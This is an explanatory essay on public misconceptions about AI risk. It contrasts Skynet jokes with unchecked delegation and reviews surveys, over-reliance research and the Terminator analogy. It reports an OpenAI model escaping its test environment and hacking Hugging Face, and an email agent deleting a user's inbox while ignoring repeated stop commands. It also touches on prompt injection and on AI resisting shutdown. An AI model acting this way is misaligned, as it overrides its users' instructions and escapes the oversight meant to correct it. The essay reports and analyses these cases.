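# Public misconceptions about AI risk: why people joke about Skynet yet accept unsafe delegation to AI systems

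## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Public misconceptions about AI risk are mistaken beliefs about which harms artificial intelligence causes, how likely they are and how they happen. Commentators often say that people picture AI risk as a machine uprising like the one in *The Terminator* and joke about it, while handing decisions and tasks to AI systems whose work they do not check.

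Takeover is an outcome in which AI systems act against people and humans permanently lose control of them. Everyday harm is harm from AI in ordinary use, such as a wrong answer that someone acts on, a crash, a leak or a deleted database. Delegation means letting an AI system decide or act in a person's place, with or without a check.

A talk in San Francisco in October 2025 shows how willing people can be to delegate to AI. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025) that he was speaking to a meetup of people who use Claude Code, an AI agent for programming. (An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering.) By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request for the user's approval, before it runs a command or changes a file. One setting, "dangerously skip permissions", turns off all the prompts.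 Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, warns in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this is unsafe in most situations. Willison's slide on why you should always use the setting got a cheer, but his slide on why you should never use it did not.

The jokes are about Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware, treats humanity as a threat and starts a nuclear war. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and "Skynet Day" became a nickname for 22 July. In *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, the Associated Press reporters Kellman and Bahr (2026) described the alarm but also reported that people were "snapping up" the benefits of AI despite the risks.

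### Three propositions

The contrast is easy to recognise, which is part of the trouble with it. It runs together three propositions, and each could be true while the others are false:

- People fear takeover more than they fear everyday harm.
- People underestimate the harm that comes from trusting AI too much.
- The fear of takeover causes that underestimate.

A survey can show what people fear most if it asks them to compare their worries. If a pollster asks about each worry separately, a respondent can be "very concerned" about all of them. Ranking makes respondents choose, but only among the worries on the pollster's list. An open question removes that limit, but respondents name whatever comes to mind first, which may be last week's news. Jokes are weaker evidence than any of these because it is often unclear what they are about. Kellman and Bahr quote a Reddit user who wrote that Skynet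 had arrived under the pleasant name of Lavender, an Israeli military tool that ranks people by how likely they are to be militants. Israel's military says that analysts examine the targets independently. Although the user mentions Skynet, the joke seems to be more about delegating decisions to an AI system than about a machine revolt.

It is harder to test whether people underestimate the harm of over-trust, because this requires comparing the harm they expect with the harm that occurs. A poll can measure only the expected harm. To measure the actual harm, researchers have to observe what people do with wrong AI outputs and record the harm that results.

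Some evidence on the expectation suggests that people know more than the claim allows. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 participants in the United States short scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure and drew on publicly reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but often unaware of failures earlier in the process, such as developers' misuse of data. So the problem is probably not that people are unaware chatbots get things wrong. Someone can know that and still misjudge how often it happens, or how likely they are to notice.

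The evidence on actual harm is patchier. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that known harms from inaccurate chatbot answers are often isolated cases, and attributes this partly to a lack of valid ways to measure them. For the paper, three language models labelled 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Incidents involving inadequate checking made up a sustained share over the decade to 2025. These reports show that the problem is real and not new, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody reports an unchecked answer that turns out fine and few people report one that does little damage.

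Testing the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI catastrophe lowers concern about present harms, requires an experiment because poll results can have several explanations. Suppose a poll found that the people most afraid of an AI takeover worried least about wrong answers. Fear of takeover might have crowded out the smaller worry, but the poll would look the same if people who use chatbots every day had grown relaxed about their mistakes while reading more than most about superintelligence. The opposite pattern would also be ambiguous, since anxious people may worry about everything, and their general anxiety could mask a real crowding-out effect. To avoid these problems, researchers can randomly assign participants to read either a text about AI catastrophe or a different text, then compare the two groups' concern about present harms. Even a clear difference in concern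 would not show that people behave differently. To test that, researchers would have to give participants some faulty AI output after the reading and see who checked it.

Fear of AI takeover could plausibly lead to carelessness, at least among specialists. *--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a forum post from around January 2026, complains that some people focused on AI safety let coding agents run completely unrestricted. It considers one argument for doing so. If today's model is too weak to take over, giving it free rein won't cause a catastrophe, and if it is strong enough, no setting on a laptop would have stopped it, so the setting seems not to matter. The post concedes that this is "somewhat of a strawman", and replies that a country under nuclear threat should still get the asbestos out of its roofs. That reply seems right, because smaller risks are still worth reducing when a larger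 one exists.

The post's other two explanations don't depend on fear of takeover: nothing terrible has happened yet, and the agents are very useful. Usefulness also better explains Willison's own conduct. The danger he described to the meetup was prompt injection, an attack in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as a file. He knows this everyday harm well, having coined the term for it, but he still turns the prompts off. He finished three side projects that way in 48 hours, and he advises doing so inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a misled agent can do little damage. Whether his delegation is unsafe depends more on the sandbox than on the prompts.

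### What people say and what they do

People's stated worry about AI is a poor guide to their behaviour. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The messages Willison reproduces on his blog show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands.

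As far as anyone can tell, Yue's worry was sincere, and she tested the agent on a small "toy" set of emails before releasing it on the real inbox. That inbox was too large for the safeguard she had used in the trial, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". These details do not support a charge of hypocrisy, or the conclusion that even experts do not believe their own warnings. Behaviour does not reveal belief any more reliably than belief predicts behaviour, so a study that measures only one does not settle the other.

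### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Researchers distinguish trust, the belief that a system will do what is wanted, from reliance, which is acting on the system's output. They usually measure trust by asking people about it, and they measure reliance by observing what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should. A person may have to use a system they distrust. Ibrahim and colleagues also list saving time and reducing workload as reasons, besides trust, that people rely on a system.

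People over-rely on an AI system when they accept a wrong output, and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Under-reliance can do just as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis, with potentially fatal results.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own checking. It produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong cue, as when a driver follows the navigation system into a closed road. It also produces errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a proofreader overlooks a misspelt name because the spellchecker left it unmarked.

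Two rates put numbers on over-reliance and under-reliance:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs seen

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ right outputs seen

If a user sees 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, the acceptance rate is 92%. The over-reliance rate is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%. The user rejected 4 of the 80 right outputs, so the under-reliance rate is 5%.

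This user catches only one error in five, but the 92% acceptance rate alone does not show that. Someone who makes no mistakes could have the same rate if the system were better, and a low rate does not prove that someone is careful. The table compares the first user with two others.

| User | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance rate | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
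|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% | 80% | 5% |
| A perfect judge with a better system | 92 of 92 | 0 of 8 | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| A suspicious user who cannot tell right from wrong | 34 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 50% | 80% | 57.5% |

A high acceptance rate therefore does not by itself show carelessness. If users approve nine in ten of an AI system's suggestions, we still need to know how many of the suggestions deserved approval.

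The over-reliance rate counts a wrong output as accepted even when the user would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose that, of the 20 wrong outputs, the first user would have got 10 wrong unaided and accepted the AI's answer on all 10. On the other 10, the user started with the right answer, kept it 4 times and switched to the AI's wrong answer 6 times. The AI misled this user only 6 times, but the rate counts all 16 acceptances. To separate the two cases, experimenters have participants answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of their 22 studies. However, most of the participants were novices and seven of the studies simulated the AI, so the rates may not apply to a radiologist or a programmer at work.

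Accept-or-reject measures can miss errors of omission entirely, because when a system gives no warning, there may be no output for anyone to accept. To test for these errors, an experimenter has to plant a problem, let the system miss it, and see whether the person finds it. Chatbot conversations are also difficult to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an answer may be partly right, and that a user may keep one sentence, drop the next and absorb the general framing over several turns. Accept-or-reject measures were not designed for that, but they fit permission prompts much better, since the user has to say yes or no.

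The rate also gives every error the same weight. If each of the 16 mistakes takes a minute to repair, and checking all 100 outputs would have taken five minutes each, the user who skipped the checking saved more than eight hours. If one of the 16 wipes a customer database, the damage could far outweigh the time saved. People seem to take this into account to some extent. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which participants were less likely to over-rely when a mistake would matter a lot, such as an unprofessional email to a boss, than when it would matter little, such as misjudging the mood of a tweet.

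### When a fear is out of proportion

Li and colleagues, adapting a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, define risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be. A fear is a misconception only if it is out of proportion to that risk. The fact that an event comes from a film, or has never happened, doesn't show that fearing it is a misconception. If an AI takeover would kill everyone alive, even a 1% chance of it amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and ranking it above chatbot errors would not be an obvious mistake. The same ranking would be badly wrong if the chance were effectively zero.

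Specialists disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. Existential catastrophe is slightly broader than takeover, since it includes disasters that people cause with AI. In Field's own survey of 111 AI experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some respondents must hold both views.

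The percentages deserve little weight because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and the answers predate the Hugging Face break-in by more than a year. The size of the split is more informative. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people working in industry 3.57. Because the experts disagree this much, a poll showing that the public fears takeover cannot establish that the public is wrong. Over-reliance is easier to judge, at least where there is a known right answer, because an experimenter can plant twenty wrong outputs and count how many of them people accept.

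## The Terminator and the use of Skynet as a joke and a warning

The uprising in *The Terminator* (1984) starts after people put a computer system, Skynet, in charge. Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says it was "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all" before it turned on everyone, including the people on its own side.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the military hands control to Skynet. A company called Cyberdyne supplies computers that fly stealth bombers without crews, and the bombers then fly with a perfect record. A bill to fund Skynet passes, the system goes online on 4 August 1997, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires missiles at Russia, because the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United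 States. The killer androids and time travel, which take up most of both films, come after the war.

The delegation, the resistance to being switched off, the nuclear war and the androids are separate ideas, and a person can find one absurd and another plausible. The delegation is the least exotic, and by ordinary standards it is even sensible, since the bombers had flown without a fault. But a good record at flying bombers is poor evidence of how a system will behave in command of nuclear weapons. The operators seem to realise this only 25 days after the handover, when they can no longer switch Skynet off. Summer Yue made a much smaller mistake of the same kind when she moved an AI agent from a toy inbox to her real one.

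### Is Skynet a fair comparison?

People who warn about AI catastrophe have often tried to distance their concerns from *The Terminator*. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected examples in a post arguing that they should stop doing so. The journalist Kelsey Piper told a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the problem. In a 2018 interview, the writer Sam Harris dismissed the idea of spontaneously malicious AI as "a cartoon fear", and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI builds the kind of system Yudkowsky warns about, made the same complaint about the pictures in 2023, according to *Reason* magazine's review of the film.

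skluug replies that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. In both films it attacks people because they threaten it. This is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence: an AI system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if nobody can switch it off, so even a system with a harmless-sounding goal could have a reason to act against the people in charge of it. skluug's basic case for concern has only two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet.

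Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper for the podcast, took up the argument in 2022 in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thinks the risk lies in Skynet launching the war, which happens offscreen, and he is happy to drop the androids from the analogy. He also likes the third film's treatment of politics, in which destroying one research programme only delays Skynet because competing militaries will keep building such systems. And he thinks films reach people whom Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* never will, admitting that he "kinda skimmed" the book himself.

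Some critics reject the comparison because they think nothing like Skynet will happen. Yglesias quotes a BBC article in which a Facebook researcher flatly said this. The article's evidence was mostly that AI systems of the time could do little more than play board games and recognise faces. The Hugging Face break-in shows that this evidence is out of date.

Other critics accept that AI can do great harm but object to how the films depict it. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a 2026 textbook chapter on *Terminator 2*, Curtin quotes the Caltech computer scientist Yisong Yue, who expects any such harm to come about quite differently. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on bias, says that pop culture has a "huge power to shape peoples' thinking". *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, quotes her and extends the point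 to American defence officials. If they imagine AI warfare as a war of Terminators, they may overlook duller uses, such as data processing and decision support, that will affect conflict sooner.

The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the plot. Yglesias and skluug defend the story of a computer that fights back when people try to switch it off, while the critics are tired of the images of metal skeletons with guns. It seems skluug is right about the computer, because its motive in the films is close to the one safety researchers describe. The films are less realistic about the machine's strength, since they show humans putting up a reasonably fair fight. Against a much more intelligent machine, skluug concedes, the outcome might be "worse than Terminator".

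Neither defender says much about the delegation. skluug's two premises cover the machine's power and its goals, but not why anyone gave it the missiles. The argument about duller uses is strongest here, because a military could come to depend on a decision-support tool without anyone being reminded of Skynet. But that argument is still about what may happen, and showing that films have this effect requires measuring what viewers believe.

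### Does fiction change what people believe?

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), produced with a Cambridge research centre, reviews the stories people tell about AI. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others. The review found that stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body and to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically fearful. One reason for the human bodies is that film and television need something to show. Stories differ in other countries, and the Royal Society's announcement of the review, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who is a friend to people in Japanese fiction.

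The review also warns that exaggerated fears can misinform debate and affect regulation. This is a reasonable expert opinion, but the workshops did not test it on any audience.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK on eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Respondents who had heard of AI said whether they knew each idea from the media or conversation, then rated how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. The table gives the results for the four fears.

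| Fear, as put to respondents | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| People become over-reliant on machines, which replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI enhances human bodies until they are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

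More people worried about over-reliance than about powerful computers, which counts against the view that the public thinks only of an uprising. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The over-reliance item also covers unemployment and loneliness, so some respondents may have been thinking only of their jobs. Cave and colleagues regret the overlap between that item and the one about AI as company. The researchers labelled the item about powerful computers "Uprising", but its wording, "more powerful than us", doesn't describe anything like a nuclear war.

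Before seeing the eight ideas, respondents described AI in their own words. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Two named *The Terminator* and six named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Some people may have pictured a robot because of a film they didn't mention.

Chatbots have since given people another image of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that when American adults were asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots and science fiction. The British survey covered a different country and used a different question, so the two results don't establish a trend.

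The fact that people think of a film first doesn't show how it affects their opinions. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, came closer to measuring that effect in an experiment they describe on the website Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked half the sample about films first, so that science fiction would be on their minds when they answered the questions about weapons. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

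Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found the same for the label, and concluded that people fear killer robots because the robots themselves are frightening, not because of the label.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about murderous machines more. The effect of question order is better evidence. Among the heaviest viewers, opposition was stronger when the film questions came first. The researchers controlled the order, so a liking for science fiction cannot explain that difference by itself. But the difference appeared only in a small subgroup, where chance findings are common.

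The experiment probably cannot rule out that the films have slowly influenced everyone. A list of film titles is a weak reminder, and people who have never seen *The Terminator* may still know what it is about. No researcher can find a comparison group of Americans unaffected by forty years of Terminator references. The results do count against the simpler claim that the public panics when a campaigner mentions killer robots.

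### Human-like language and frightening content

Critics also worry that when news articles describe a program as thinking or deciding, they encourage readers to mistakenly believe it has human motives, as Skynet does. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this claim on 815 people in the United States.

Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. Four of the packets were neutral explainers, seven or eight pages long, about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest films or products). Each topic had two versions with the same content, one that described the systems in human-like terms and one that used plainer language. For example, the human-like packet on language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think",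 while the plainer one referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

The researchers compared how readers' views changed with each version on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm, whether AI will replace human workers and whether humans risk losing control. With the two topics combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The study covered only one reading session, and Hou and colleagues say that years of such language could still matter.

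A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a comparison to nuclear weapons. The 97 people who read it became more negative about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none. Readers also lost some confidence that testing could make AI safe. The result on loss of human control, the fear at the centre of the *Terminator* films, was inconclusive.

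So a text about catastrophe can darken people's general view of AI in under an hour without clearly persuading them that humans will lose control of it. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect on beliefs about control. The measures of control and testing were also rougher, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading and compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is the most reliable of the three. The study did not test the distraction hypothesis's prediction that such a text also makes people less worried about everyday harm.

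### Politeness in case of an uprising

All this research concerns serious uses of the idea, but most people probably encounter Skynet as a joke. Such a joke may signal that the speaker doesn't believe in the danger, or ease the discomfort of a speaker who half believes in it. It may also make someone who seriously warns about AI look foolish, as when a listener responds by asking whether the Terminator is coming. No study seems to have tested whether Skynet jokes or memes have any of these effects.

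The closest thing to data on jokes about an AI uprising concerns one of them, that people say "please" and "thank you" to a chatbot so that the machines will spare them later. The publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the UK in December 2024. About 70% of those who used AI said they were polite to it, and 18% of the polite users in the United States and 17% in the UK gave a possible uprising as the reason. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports this as 12% of AI users and treats the answer as a sign of fear. Only about half of the respondents used AI, so the 12% is roughly 60 people.

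It is impossible to tell how many of the 60 were joking, because people who were joking and people who were frightened would have picked the same answer. The choice of answers may also have encouraged people to pick the funny one. The rest of the polite users, 82% and 83%, said politeness was nice or the right thing to do, so the two reasons account for everyone. Other surveys found other reasons. In July 2025 the pollster Ipsos interviewed 2,189 adults in Great Britain for *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, and 36% thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely. In a 2024 survey of 2,000 Americans, Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 68% of the polite users said "it's just my way".

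In the same American survey, a larger share, some 39%, thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day "be taken into account somehow". That wording could describe a vengeful Skynet or, equally, a company that keeps its chat logs. The respondents came from opt-in panels, so the percentage may not hold for Americans in general.

A person might also be polite to AI as a precaution without expecting an uprising. The Prindle Institute (2025), which publishes on ethics, compares the habit to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safest to act as if God exists because the consequences of being wrong are so severe. Similarly, saying "thank you" takes almost no effort, while a hostile superintelligence could be catastrophic. On this reading, the joke describes a sincere precaution against something the person considers possible but very unlikely, and does not much fear.

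People may not be placing the bet very often. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse, unsoftened commands, polite in only 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. By contrast, 67% of British chatbot users told Ipsos that they "always" or "sometimes" use polite language. Some of this gap doesn't come from misreporting. A person who says "please" once a week can truthfully answer "sometimes", and a programmer who makes fifty blunt requests a day counts fifty times in the conversations but once in a poll. But in Future's survey, 70% of users said they were always polite, which is hard to reconcile with 5.6% of conversations unless many of them overstated how polite they are.

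There is some indirect evidence that Skynet jokes make serious speakers look foolish. skluug suspects the real reason experts deny that their warnings resemble the film is that people think its plot is crazy and the experts don't want to sound crazy. skluug thinks this denial is dishonest and bound to fail, because the plot sounds crazy largely on account of the machine that exterminates humanity, which is the part experts want people to take seriously. Piper's remarks fit this account, since she, at least, worried aloud that listeners would find the whole subject "ridiculous" and chose her words accordingly. An experimenter could separately test whether a Skynet joke makes an audience take a warning less seriously by playing the same warning to two groups and having a heckler make the joke in front of only one.

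## The polls of autumn 2026: what Americans say they fear

In September 2026 several pollsters asked Americans directly about the danger of an AI catastrophe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat), and 25% had little or no concern.

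Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

These answers are compatible. Even if everyone who chose autonomous agents was also worried about survival, at least 40% of adults were worried about survival but did not put agents first. The survival question also covers any threat from AI, so someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with a chatbot's help would give the same answer as someone who expects Skynet. The 73% is therefore not the share of Americans who fear a takeover.

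The 52% to 33% result is evidence against the idea that people fear a machine uprising most. It is less informative about everyday harm, because both options were about harm to humanity. Neither option fit a respondent whose main worry was a wrong answer about medication.

In its closest question to everyday harm, Quinnipiac asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 53% expected more harm than good while 34% expected the reverse. The share expecting more harm had already risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), so it hardly changed during a summer of alarming news about AI agents. But respondents could have taken "harm" to mean a lost job as easily as an unchecked answer, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

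### What happened before the polls

The Hugging Face break-in in July had already given people a real case of an AI system exceeding its instructions. In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked to a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the hack.

People inside the industry were also warning about AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes an Anthropic researcher who resigned that month and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it.

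The polling firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, within days of that essay. News reports say "about two-thirds" of Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune also reports that 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, which adds up to 63%. That total is a better figure to use than two-thirds, which is nearly 67% and outside the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points.

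Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave some other answer or didn't know. The headline's "terrified" goes beyond the data, because Public First asked people how big the risk was, not how frightened they were, and only 37% put it above moderate.

Other polls from the same weeks also found a lot of unease, but they asked about different things:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it.
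- The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September asked how serious the risks of AI are. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans said "very serious".
- An AP-NORC poll in early October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports.

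Only the CBS question is clearly about AI acting by itself. Someone could think AI is moving too fast because of data centres or schoolwork, or call its risks very serious because of fraud.

### Is the fear still a joke, or an error from the films?

The answers about policy suggest that most people take AI risk seriously, though they may also joke about Skynet. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the same poll, 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% thought the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). About half of the *Politico* respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill everyone mean it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

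Films also can't easily explain the recent rise in fear, because it occurred among liberals but not conservatives, and both groups have had the same *Terminator* films for forty years. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares September 2026 with 2023. Concern that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. News and party politics are better explanations. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about human extinction, which may have held conservatives' concern down.

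The *Politico* poll shows a smaller political gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. Those who thought it "almost certain" were evenly split between the two groups. Perhaps some Trump voters think the risk is real but aren't concerned about it, though Trump voters and self-described conservatives are not the same group, and the questions differed.

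When people react to AI in their own words, they rarely mention science fiction. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* describes a poll, taken some time after 2023, in which 1% of voters mentioned science-fiction fears and 10% said they were afraid of AI or thought it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. So the fear hasn't risen steadily, and the September polls may have been taken near a peak.

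In September 2026 an American could have become worried about AI by reading the news, without having seen the films. The heads of two leading AI companies had publicly expressed the same worry, and most of the AI experts in Field's survey thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. None of this shows that the fear is accurate. The 17% who answered "almost certain" look overconfident, given how much specialists disagree, unless they meant only that AI will almost certainly become capable of destroying humanity.

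### How the question changes the answer

Three other surveys show how much people's answers depend on the question. The first, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the September alarm. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of those surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

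"Don't care" is too strong a description of that quarter. Each voter could choose only two issues, and someone who chose prices and health care may still care about extinction. The result does show that people can believe in catastrophe without making it one of their main voting issues.

In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that 4% of the population would choose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Separately, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

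Around March 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various effects of technology. While 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about twice as many were concerned about effects on misinformation (84%), privacy (83%), children's development (79%) and government surveillance (76%). This is better evidence on everyday harm than the Quinnipiac choice, because the same people rated everyday harms and extinction on the same scale. The poll wasn't specifically about AI, though, and many respondents must have had social media in mind.

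The table puts these results beside those from September.

| What the respondent said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction, out of a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4% |
| AI is one of my two top issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9% |
| The same, within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22% |
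| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Autonomous agents concern me more than people using AI to do harm | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 33% |
| I am concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, about March 2026 | 41% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | *Politico*, in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% |
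| I am concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |

Some of the spread from 4% to 73% is probably a real change in opinion, since the lowest figure is more than three years older than the highest. Comparing surveys taken close together makes it easier to separate the effect of wording from change over time. In a YouGov poll taken shortly before the Rethink Priorities survey, 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, with no deadline specified. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 22% thought it at least moderately likely within fifty years. The scales were not identical, but the deadline probably explains much of the difference, because respondents given no deadline may be thinking many centuries ahead.

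How a poll describes AI may also affect the answers. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% of respondents expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question a couple of months later without that phrase, and 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines. But its own poll also offered more answer options between good and harm, so some people who would have called the balance equal in Monmouth's poll may have leaned towards "good", and the 39-point gap can't all be attributed to the phrase.

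The September polls also differ on what to do about AI. *Politico* found that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and wanted to pause its development, while 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing seem to prefer a slowdown when it is offered.

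### Why worry is not a probability

People who say they are very concerned about a risk don't necessarily think it is likely. Rethink Priorities points out that someone who is "concerned" about extinction could mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, that they feel anxious about it, or some mixture of these. A parent can be very concerned about a child being kidnapped while knowing that it almost never happens.

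Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, and less than 10% worried a lot or more. A YouGov poll at about the same time found 46% concerned that AI might end the human race. Many of those people evidently worried little about AI from day to day. Nobody seems to have repeated the daily-worry question since the Hugging Face break-in, and the answer could be different now.

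In the same survey, worry about AI was more closely linked to expecting it to do more harm than good overall than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may dwell on problems they feel able to do something about. But it concedes that "more harm than good" may simply cover every kind of complaint about AI.

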